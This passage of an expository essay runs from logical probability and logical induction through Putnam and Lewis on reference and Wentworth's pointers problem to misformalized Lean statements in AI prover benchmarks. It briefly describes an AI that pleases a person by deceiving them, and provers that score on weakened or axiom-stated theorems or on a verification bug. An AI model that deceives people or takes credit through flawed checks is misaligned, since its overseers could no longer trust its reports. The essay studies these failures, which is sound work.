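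By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment, and no program computes it. An agent that runs as a program therefore has to give some probability to nonstandard numbers. Without the Gaifman condition, Mercier and colleagues find coherent assignments that are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its estimate of each probability so that the estimates approach the right value. But one can never tell how close the current estimate is, and they conclude that such an assignment is of no practical use to finite reasoners.

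### Waiting for somebody else to press the button

Agents that satisfy the reflection condition can also put off pressing the button forever. Suppose all the agents in the row use the same P, and each presses the button unless it is at least 99% confident that a later agent will. Let L(n) again be the sentence "some agent after n presses the button".

1. Suppose P(L(n)) is below 0.99.
2. If an agent after n + 1 presses, then an agent after n presses. So P(L(n + 1)) is no higher than P(L(n)), and it is below 0.99 too.
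3. By reflection, it is certain that Pr(L(n + 1)) is below 0.99. This means that it is certain that agent n + 1 presses.
4. Agent n + 1 comes after agent n, so P(L(n)) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

Every agent is therefore at least 99% confident that a later one will press, and none of them does. The argument works for any other threshold above zero, including complete certainty.

Reflective oracles, which developed out of this probabilistic logic, have the same weakness. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a query consists of a fraction p and a program that outputs 0 or 1. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. *Embedded Universal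 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a program that asks the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer 1 exactly half the time. This makes reflective oracles useful for describing players who predict one another, as in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

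In the button example, let program n check agents n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and output 1 if it finds one that presses the button. Agent n asks the oracle whether program n outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.99, and presses if the answer is no. If no later agent presses, program n runs forever without an output. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also covers programs that may not halt, and lets the oracle divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. The oracle may therefore treat every one of these programs as certain to output 1. In that case no agent ever presses, and all the oracle's answers still satisfy the definition.

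A device that could decide whether any given program halts would expose the mistake. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that reflective oracles cannot be used for this, because their random answers leave out too much information.

One reply is to discount later presses, so that pressing at once is worth more than waiting. Discounting also removes the freedom that let the oracle go wrong. Without discounting, the value of waiting is the value of the next agent's situation. If every agent puts that value at 1, all their estimates agree, even if no press ever comes. If each step of delay halves the value, putting off the press forever is worth nothing.

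More generally, the reply requires a continuous utility function, meaning that sufficiently late events make very little difference to utility. This changes the agent's goal, as discounting does. It implies, for instance, that a flourishing civilisation that dies out at some sufficiently late date is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### Logical induction

A later approach gives each sentence a probability that changes from day to day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile, a slow program lists the theorems of some theory, which we can take to be PA. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper describes a program that produces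 such prices. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

A logical inductor can consider sentences about its own prices on a particular day, such as "this sentence's price on day n will be below 0.8". As n grows, the sentence's price on day n approaches 0.8, much as the earlier sentence S had probability 0.3. After day n, though, a calculation settles whether the sentence is true, so this self-reference doesn't require a gap smaller than every ordinary fraction. Logical inductors also come to trust their later prices, in the sense that today's price for a sentence approaches the price they expect on a given later day.

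The price of each sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ), and these limits are coherent. If PA does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is greater than zero. A trader could start with $1 and spend 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price converged to zero, the trader would buy unlimited shares for a total of $1. PA never rules out that each share will pay $1, so the trader's possible profits would be unlimited by the standard that Garrabrant and colleagues use, and the definition of a logical inductor forbids this.

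If PA is consistent, it does not refute ¬Con(PA), so P∞(¬Con(PA)) is greater than zero. The inductor therefore never becomes certain that PA is consistent, however long it runs. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of the sentence "no PA-proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. PA proves each of these sentences by calculation. The calculation may take far longer than n days, but the inductor learns the pattern before then. If the price kept falling noticeably below 1, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying at the low price and waiting for the proof.

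Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this alone is unimpressive, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the probability they assign on day n to "the n-th theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest proofs of a contradiction are extremely long.

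In the limit, the inductor assigns positive probability to "PA has a proof of a contradiction" but probability zero to "PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols" for every ordinary m. All the probability of a contradiction therefore comes from models in which the proof has a nonstandard length. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor does not rule out nonstandard numbers because the list of theorems never provides evidence against them.

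In the limit, logical induction gives probability zero to all the true sentences of arithmetic taken together. If that probability were positive, we could choose a true sentence σ that ruled out enough alternatives to leave the full set of truths with more than half of the remaining probability. A sentence would then be true exactly when its probability given σ was more than one half. Since P∞ is limit-computable, a formula of arithmetic could express this condition and so define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Logical induction therefore doesn't single out the standard numbers either, even though it gives each true sentence positive probability.

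### Aims with and without a deadline

An agent's remaining doubt matters less and less if its aims have a deadline. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA and would cause harm if it halted, and the agent can spend resources on protection. If PA is consistent, the program never halts. If the agent counts only harm within the next f(n) steps, for some computable f, it learns to treat protection as almost worthless. If it counts harm at any time, the probability of harm never falls to zero, and a large enough harm would justify spending almost any amount of resources on protection.

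This holds even if the agent starts from a false theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its theory gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Conditioning an inductor for PA on ¬Con(PA) therefore gives one for Solovay's theory, PA + ¬Con(PA). The probability it assigns to "the search halts" approaches 1, but for any computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to "the search halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. An agent that used it would be wrong about whether the search ever halts, but would learn to predict correctly what happens by any computable deadline.

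Discounting makes many goals without a deadline behave almost like goals with one. But an agent that values a button press equally at any time may give significant weight to presses that happen only at nonstandard times.

These results hold as time goes to infinity, and they give no date by which the prices become accurate. Even if every price were set to zero on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that an agent with a deadline next year will have good enough probabilities by then.

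## What ties the words of a theory to things in the world?

Axioms can fix their model only up to a relabelling of its objects. This does no harm in arithmetic, because any objects in the right arrangement can serve as the numbers. It does matter for a theory about cats, because relabelling the objects can turn it into a theory about cherries while every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam used this fact to ask what ties our words to some things rather than others. The question also arises for an AI system whose goal concerns cats, people or happiness.

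### Swapping cats and cherries

Take a world with only four objects: two cats, Felix and Molly, and two cherries, Alpha and Beta. Molly is asleep, and Felix is sniffing Alpha. Now pair Felix with Alpha and Molly with Beta, and reinterpret every word by putting each object's partner in its place:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Alpha |
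| "Molly" | Molly | Beta |
| "Alpha" | Alpha | Felix |
| "Beta" | Beta | Molly |
| "is a cat" | Felix and Molly | Alpha and Beta |
| "is a cherry" | Alpha and Beta | Felix and Molly |
| "is asleep" | Molly | Beta |
| "is sniffing" | Felix, then Alpha | Alpha, then Felix |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now names Alpha and "is a cat" now applies to Alpha. "Alpha is asleep" is still false, because "Alpha" now names Felix and "is asleep" applies only to Beta. General sentences keep their truth values too. "Every cat is asleep" is false on the usual interpretation because of Felix, and on the swapped one because of Alpha.

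The same method works for any domain and any rearrangement π of its objects. Each name of an object x becomes a name of π(x), and each predicate applies to π(x) exactly when it originally applied to x. The simplest sentences then keep their truth values, and so do sentences built from them with "not", "and" or "for all", since the domain as a whole hasn't changed. Second-order sentences keep theirs too, so the logic that made arithmetic categorical can't settle which objects the words refer to.

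One might object that the two interpretations agree only about how things happen to be. If Molly woke up, "Molly is asleep" should become false, but on the swapped interpretation the sentence is about a cherry. Putnam's answer was to let the reinterpretation vary with the situation. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his example, which concerns the sentence "a cat is on a mat":

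- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words have their usual meaning.
- In all other situations, the reinterpretation brings in quarks, in such a way that the sentence is false.

The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the original. So settling when each sentence would be true doesn't settle what its words stand for. In a milder case from ordinary language, "someone is buying a car" and "someone is selling a car" are true in the same situations, though "buying" and "selling" differ in meaning.

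### "Just more theory"

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) argues against metaphysical realism, the view that even the best theory people could ever have might be false. The argument starts from an ideal theory that meets every requirement scientists could reasonably impose and agrees with all possible observations. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model. Wherever an object in the model corresponds to something observable, we replace it with the real thing. The resulting interpretation is right about everything observable and makes the whole theory true. If an intended interpretation is just one that fits the theory and the observations, then this interpretation is intended, and the ideal theory cannot be false.

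*Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) illustrates what the argument assumes with a theory whose only non-logical word is "water". The theory implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the world contains only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false whenever "water" stands for water. Putnam can make it true only by letting "water" stand for something else.

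Putnam rejected the obvious reply that "cat" stands for cats because cats, and not cherries, lead people to use the word. He answered that adding a causal theory of reference to the rest of science "is just adding more theory". Suppose we add some uses of the word "cat" to the small world's domain, along with the sentence "cats cause uses of the word 'cat'". The swap also reinterprets "cause" to relate the cherries to those uses, so the new sentence is true on the swapped interpretation too. The same method works for any other condition we write down.

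Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) traces the trouble to the idea that descriptions alone give words their reference. Descriptions often can give a new word its reference. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and if one person committed them, the name refers to that person. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. If we tried to introduce our whole vocabulary this way, starting with only logical words, then in almost any large enough world there would be countless ways to match the words to things that made the descriptions true.

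According to Lewis, a further condition on reference can constrain interpretations without being part of the theory. An interpretation has to satisfy the condition, rather than make a statement of the condition true. For example, a causal link between cats and the word "cat" could fix what the word refers to even if nobody described the link.

A sceptic can ask what the words "causal link" refer to, and ask again after every answer. Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, concedes that nobody can win an argument against a sceptic who keeps doing this. But the person answering may have correctly described what fixes reference, using words that refer because of that same link. Lewis thinks the real lesson is that our intentions alone do not fix what we refer to, because any intention we can express needs interpreting too.

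This shows that Putnam hasn't ruled out every further condition. It leaves open which condition there is, and Lewis's main reason for believing in one is that Putnam's conclusion is absurd.

Van Fraassen doubts that we need to find something that ties our own words to things. An anthropologist with only recordings of an unknown language can't settle what its words stand for, but we aren't in that position with our own language. We can point out that an interpretation of English is wrong unless it assigns cats to "cat". If we couldn't describe the things in the world at all, we couldn't specify an interpretation that swaps them either. Van Fraassen compares this with choosing a North Pole, which nobody can do on a perfectly uniform sphere but anyone can do on the Earth, because there are other ways to identify places on it.

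That is a good answer for people who worry about their own words. It is less useful to someone building an AI system to pursue a goal written in symbols. The builder knows what "cat" stands for, but the system may be closer to the anthropologist's position.

### Causal accounts and the words of language models

Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke had developed a causal picture of reference. Someone names a thing while in contact with it, and others learn the name, intend to use it for the same thing, and pass it on. People at the end of such a chain can refer to the thing even if they know almost nothing about it. In a recent example, a man called Luke has read a single sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The belief he forms is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano.

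The picture explains well why "cat" doesn't stand for cherries, since people learn the word in the presence of cats. But *Models and Reality* points out that it explains only how reference passes from one speaker to another, because the naming ceremony assumes that somebody can already single out the thing to be named. Some philosophers propose instead that a term refers to the main source of the beliefs people express with it. Putnam replies that the main source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, in which case "electron" would refer to textbooks.

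Nor can a causal account rule out nonstandard numbers, because numbers have no effects.

Putnam also raised the question for computers. Psychologists often compare the brain to a computer that works in an internal language. If the brain's program is all there is to its understanding of that language, and the program deals only with what is inside the computer, it is hard to see how the symbols could stand for anything outside it.

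Philosophers now ask what, if anything, ties a language model's words to things, since these models learn mostly from text. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that these words may well refer to things. The model receives only strings of symbols, but the strings come from people whose words have histories connecting them to things. If a person can refer to Peano after reading one sentence about him, perhaps a language model can too.

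Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history isn't enough to fix what it refers to. Every water molecule contains oxygen, so oxygen was present whenever water played a part in the history of the word "water". The history therefore can't explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. Speakers' deference to chemists could help explain this, since chemists call pure H₂O "water" but not pure oxygen. But chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the task. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one doing an isotope-sensitive experiment may not. Ostertag also notes that in Kripke's account each speaker must intend to use a word with the same reference as the person they learned it from, and it is an open question whether language models have such intentions.

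None of this shows that language models' words don't refer. People's words have the same histories, and people refer to water, so something besides history must help their words refer. The two sides would need to settle whether language models have it too.

### Some groups of things are more natural than others

Lewis thought that causal accounts often give the right answer, but only because speakers' own descriptions of what they mean tend to mention causes. He therefore adapted a different kind of condition from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, one that concerns the things we refer to. Most groupings are arbitrary. Lewis describes an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other groups, such as pieces of silver, contain things that really are alike. Lewis calls these elite, or natural, and considers them better candidates for reference.

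Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. The chain for "cat" would be very long, but the chain for a random assortment of objects would be far longer. The correct interpretation of a language best balances making speakers' total theory true with giving their words natural referents.

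In the four-object world, the swap makes "is asleep" apply to anything whose partner is asleep. That is an unnatural group, because the pairing of cats with cherries was arbitrary. "Is a cat" now applies to cherries, which are still a reasonably natural group. In Putnam's more elaborate version, even "cat" needs a definition with several cases. Lewis's condition counts against both reinterpretations, but it doesn't settle what every word refers to. He accepts that a word for rabbits might equally well stand for temporal stages of rabbits, a possibility that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous.

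One could extend the idea to arithmetic by treating the ordinary numbers as a more natural structure than any nonstandard model. Physics is little help here because no observation distinguishes them, so the claim would need other support.

In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers asks whether naturalness can overrule the considered judgements of well-informed speakers. If it can, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Few people would accept that. If it can't, naturalness seems to matter only because speakers care about it. For example, "gold" refers to the element and not to fool's gold as well, but people who learned the facts about fool's gold made that judgement themselves. Chalmers raises the same dilemma for causal accounts.

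A middle position uses naturalness only to break ties that speakers' judgements leave open. Chalmers finds this odd, because once the word "natural" has its reference, speakers' own theories could settle what their other words refer to. He suggests that the way people reason with a word is a more promising external condition. Still, a tie-breaker is enough to answer the permutation argument, since the swapped interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true as the usual one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a related view, in which naturalness only decides between grammars that give sentences the same truth conditions. He calls it coherent but unmotivated, and asks why we should want the meanings of words to be natural and not just convenient for linguists.

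In 2018 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raised a more basic challenge. He imagined people who group things in ways we find arbitrary, and who have their own counterpart of "natural" for the groups they favour. Each community's words are better by its own standard, so Lewis needs a reason why naturalness is the standard that matters rather than its counterpart. A defender can reply that a rival standard doesn't make the difference between gold and fool's gold any less objective, but that objectivity doesn't by itself explain why words should follow the difference.

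### Kripke's puzzle about addition

In 1982 Kripke published a puzzle, based on his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that is easy to confuse with Putnam's. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this may be the wrong answer, given what the person has always meant by "plus". Perhaps the person meant another operation, "quus":

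x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5, not 125. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer.

Saying that the person learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't answer the sceptic. The person has counted only finitely many heaps, so the same question arises about what they meant by "count". The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't seem to be enough either. People are disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. A disposition also concerns what the person will answer, while the sceptic asked what they ought to answer.

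PA rules out quus if we hold the meaning of "successor" fixed. By the addition rule, 1 + 57 is the successor of 1 + 56, so it must be 58, but 1 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic will reply that the person has applied that rule only to small numbers, and may have meant it to hold only for them.

Kripke's puzzle depends on past use being finite. Addition and quus give different answers to some sums, so working out one more, 68 + 57, would tell them apart, and the sceptic would then have to raise the limit above 57. An endless record of correct sums would answer the sceptic about addition. Putnam's swap leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged, so no further use of the language could reveal it, not even an endless list of true sentences about cats.

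Some replies apply to both puzzles. Addition has a simpler definition than quus, so Lewis could call it more natural. Chalmers thinks our considered judgements about particular pairs of numbers already favour addition. *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) defends a claim close to Kripke's, that the physical facts about any system that appears to follow rules never single out one logical or mathematical description of what it does. If so, examining a calculator's circuits would not establish that it adds.

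Kripke's form of the problem is more familiar to engineers. Any finite set of training examples fits many rules, though a later example may show that a system has learned the wrong one.

### Finding a person's concerns in an AI system's picture of the world

Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a place the pictures don't show, so the person ranks that world as high as worlds without one. In another, the pictures include a news report about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The system may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

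This example comes from *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He represents the person as an ideal agent whose world-model is a network of variables connected by cause and effect. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where u is its utility function and X stands for the variables in its model. Most of these variables, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are latent, which means the agent infers them from observations instead of observing them directly.

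The agent cares about the actual values of these variables, not its own estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if no news of the friend ever comes. An AI system that aimed only to raise this person's estimate of the friend's happiness could succeed by deceiving them. But the variables belong to the person's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this want.

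The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or which variables in the AI system's own model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. A system that uses the person's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

Two ways around the problem don't work well. One is for the system to ask the person to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. Nobody can foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions have no place in the person's world-model, just as genetic engineering would have had none a thousand years ago. The other is to infer values from behaviour. A person's choices depend only on that person's estimates, and the system can't learn from them how much the person values things those choices can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will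 never meet.

Putnam's difficulty is that a theory has too many possible interpretations. The word "ghost" has the opposite problem, since nothing in the world fits it well. An engineer's situation is easier than Putnam's, because the person and the AI system live in the same world and can examine the same trees. The engineer doesn't have to convince a sceptic that "tree" refers to anything. A capable AI system may also understand very well what people mean by "tree". But its goal has to involve that concept, and understanding the word doesn't guarantee that it will.

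### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Wentworth thinks many latent variables correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells us something about others. Because the pattern helps with prediction, an alien or an AI system with a very different world-model could recognise it too.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this. According to Wentworth, only a small part of the detailed information about a thing matters to what happens far away from it. A tree's size and species affect what happens at a distance, but the position of each molecule has little effect. The hypothesis is that many different learners will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people ordinarily use. If this is right, an AI system will already contain something close to our concept of a tree,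 and the pointers problem becomes one of finding that concept.

The natural abstraction hypothesis resembles Lewis's account in holding that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others because of how the world is. But Lewis measures naturalness by distance from fundamental physics, while Wentworth measures it by usefulness for prediction. Lewis's condition is also supposed to fix reference whether or not anybody notices which groups are natural. The hypothesis predicts what learners will do, so experiments can count for or against it.

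Some experiments support it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to test whether AI models trained separately on images and on text represented the same items as similar. More capable language models matched the image models more closely, as one would expect if both were converging on the same representation of the world. Because the test paired each picture with its caption, sharing only an overall arrangement, which swapping cats and cherries also preserves, would not have been enough. But the best scores were only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap was noise.

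Other findings count against it. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that standard image classifiers relied heavily on texture. The classifiers tended to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people went by the shape and called it a cat. The classifiers and the people agreed on ordinary photographs, so their concepts differed visibly only in unusual cases. The researchers also found that training on images with altered textures made a classifier rely more on shape, which suggests that the concepts a learner forms depend on its data as well as on the world.

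Both experiments concern things that can be photographed, so they give little evidence about whether AI systems and people would also converge on concepts such as consent or well-being, whose boundaries people dispute.

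## How often do machine-checked statements fail to say what their authors meant?

It can be hard to tell whether a formal goal involving a disputed concept, such as consent, means what its author meant. In mathematics, an expert can usually tell by comparing the formal statement with the original. Several research groups have done this for statements written in Lean, a programming language that people and AI systems also use to write mathematical definitions and proofs. A formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one is called a misformalization, even if it is well formed and has a correct proof.

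### What Lean guarantees

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof. Anyone can also export the proof and check it with a different program, as Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). If the kernel accepts the proof, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the statement follows from those axioms. The check doesn't show whether the formal statement correctly expresses the original problem.

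Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The faulty version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

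Anyone who tries to prove that version will fail and may notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an Olympiad problem that requires solvers to prove an inequality about triangles and find the cases in which equality holds. Some widely used Lean versions leave out the equality cases.

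The checking has also failed. Before version 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs. The kernel has had bugs too. Lean's developers fix such bugs as people find them, and a separate tool, Comparator, rechecks proofs under stricter rules. These measures increase confidence that the formal statement is true, but they can't show that it matches what its author meant.

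### Subtraction that stops at zero

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers has to return a natural number for every pair of inputs, and no natural number equals −1. Lean's definition therefore returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. It uses a predecessor operation that takes n + 1 to n, and takes 0 to 0:

- n − 0 = n
- n − (m + 1) = the predecessor of n − m

Now take the statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. At n = 5 it holds, since 4 + 1 = 5. At n = 0 it fails:

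1. By the second rule, 0 − 1 is the predecessor of 0 − 0.
2. By the first rule, 0 − 0 is 0, and the predecessor of 0 is 0. So 0 − 1 = 0.
3. Therefore (0 − 1) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, which is not 0.

Lean rejects any proof that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n, but accepts a proof that some natural number n has (n − 1) + 1 ≠ n. That looks absurd to a reader who takes the minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction. The equation fails at 0 because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 in the natural numbers. Since 0 is an ordinary number, the failure has nothing to do with nonstandard numbers. The author can repair the statement by adding the condition n ≥ 1 or by declaring n to be an integer. Lean's mathematical library also assigns values to some other undefined operations. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number.

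In a longer statement the effect is harder to see. One problem in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 problems in Lean, defines two sets:

- M contains a² + 1 for each positive whole number a, so M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …}.
- N contains b² − 4b + 5 for each positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N = {1, 2, 5, 10, …}.

M is therefore a proper subset of N, as the problem asks the solver to prove. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so Lean replaces b² − 4b with 0 when it would be negative. This happens for b = 1, 2 and 3, and the whole expression then equals 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, a proper subset of M. The formal statement looks like a word-for-word translation, but it reverses the relation between the two sets.

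Zero can also make a statement too easy to prove. A problem in another collection, CombiBench, concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters but not after any smaller number of letters. An early Lean version required that the word not repeat every N′ letters for any N′ less than N. This includes N′ = 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word can meet this requirement, so the theorem's assumptions are contradictory and any conclusion follows from them.

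### Kinds of misformalization

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities maintain a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Their paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), uses three levels to classify 291 misformalizations that contributors had found and fixed. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the person or AI system writing the Lean version makes a mistake. At the underspecified level, the informal text leaves something for experts to fill in. At the source level, the informal text itself is not what its author intended.

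| Level | Type | Example | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols in an unexpected way | misplaced brackets around a limit | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic: the writer overlooks how Lean represents numbers or operations | "all coefficients are odd", when Lean also counts the zeros above a polynomial's highest power | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: the writer gets a condition, a connective or a "for all" wrong | fixing a graph's vertices in advance, when the problem allows any choice | 140 (48%) |
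| Underspecified | Implicit convention | a claim meant only for sufficiently large numbers | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting: the problem changes as people repeat it | "at most" drops out | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical: the source contains a real error | a missing upper bound | 1 (0.3%) |

About 87% of the cases are at the translation level. In those cases the author stated the intended meaning explicitly in the text, and a careful reader who knew both the mathematics and Lean could have found the mistake by comparing the text with the Lean statement. The remaining cases are harder to find this way, because a Lean statement can match the text exactly and still differ from what the author meant.

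### How common are they?

The 291 fixes equal about 4% of the collection, but this figure reflects only the mistakes that people have found. The researchers also audited 100 statements, drawn at random from those that are not open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful:

- Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard to prove.
- Four were unprovable as written.
- Three were weaker than the original, so an AI system could have received credit for proving less than the problem asked.

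Half of the 100 were supporting items, such as tests of definitions and textbook results, so the figure is not the rate for research problems alone. Open conjectures have no known proof to compare the statement with, and *Formal Conjectures* warns that subtle errors may remain until somebody finds a proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common hazards. They ran the programs on 13 released versions of five collections that developers use to score AI provers. The versions contain about 10,000 problems, and the programs raised 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction on natural numbers. A warning means that the program couldn't prove the operation safe, not that the statement is wrong. Several of the versions are copies or revisions of the same collection, so the total counts some problems more than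 once.

A computer could confirm the defect in 398 of the findings, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. About half of these seem to come from one collection, ProverBench, where the programs found 199 uses of axioms. If a file states a theorem as an axiom, an AI system can "prove" it by citing the axiom. This is a serious flaw in a test but not a mistranslation, so neither 4,833 nor 398 measures how often statements are misformalized.

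Defects can raise or lower an AI system's score. The same researchers corrected by hand the statements of 20 problems with confirmed defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead. When the researchers tested provers on a version of the ProofNet collection that repairs overly easy statements, scores fell.

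### When an AI system proves the wrong Erdős problem

The DeepMind collection includes many of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Problem 918 concerns colouring the points of a graph so that joined points have different colours. It uses the infinite size ℵ₀, which is the size of the set of natural numbers, and the next two larger sizes, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In the version in circulation, the goal was to find a graph with ℵ₂ points that needs ℵ₂ colours, and in which any ℵ₁ of the points need exactly ℵ₀ colours.

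AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for finding Lean proofs, discovered that a draft formal version had a trivial answer. A short argument shows why there is no such graph:

1. Take any ℵ₁ of the points and colour them with ℵ₀ colours.
2. There are more points than colours, and in fact some colour must cover ℵ₁ points.
3. No two of those points are joined, because they have the same colour. So one colour is enough for them, and they don't need ℵ₀.

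Erdős and András Hajnal wrote "at most ℵ₀" in 1968, which allows sets that need only one colour. A paper Erdős published in 1969 left out the "at most", and the draft followed the later wording. AlphaProof solved the formal problem correctly, but its solution did not answer the question Erdős and Hajnal had asked.

In Problem 728 the source itself omitted a condition. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. It requires a and b to be larger than a given multiple εn of n, and a + b to exceed n by more than C log n for a given constant C. But one can simply take n = 1, any a larger than ε, and b = a + 1. Then a + b − n = 2a, and the division gives

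(2a)! ÷ (a! × (a + 1)!)

This is a Catalan number, which is always whole. The other condition also holds, since log 1 = 0. The intended question also limited how far a + b may exceed n, and concerned only small ε. That limit rules out choosing n = 1 and making a arbitrarily large.

Accounts differ on what was wrong with the formal statement of Problem 124. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to prove a version from the collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until it found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. They may be describing different faults. If the only fault was the unused assumption, deleting it leaves a correct proof of the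 intended statement, but if the conclusion was too weak, the original problem remained unsolved.

A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a warning that the statement may be misformalized. DeepMind's researchers regularly run AlphaProof on the collection, trying both to prove and to disprove the statements, and the results they inspect are mostly misformalizations. But this method finds only mistakes that make a statement easy to settle. It would probably have missed the seven statements in the audit that were slightly wrong but no easier.

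### How well can AI systems find the mismatches?

In a large project, a statement's meaning may depend on definitions in many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can review such statements. Its 197 cases come from the development histories of 18 Lean projects. Each case pairs a mathematical claim from a paper or other source with its Lean version and the project definitions that version depends on. The reference labels mark 110 cases as mismatched and 87 as faithful.

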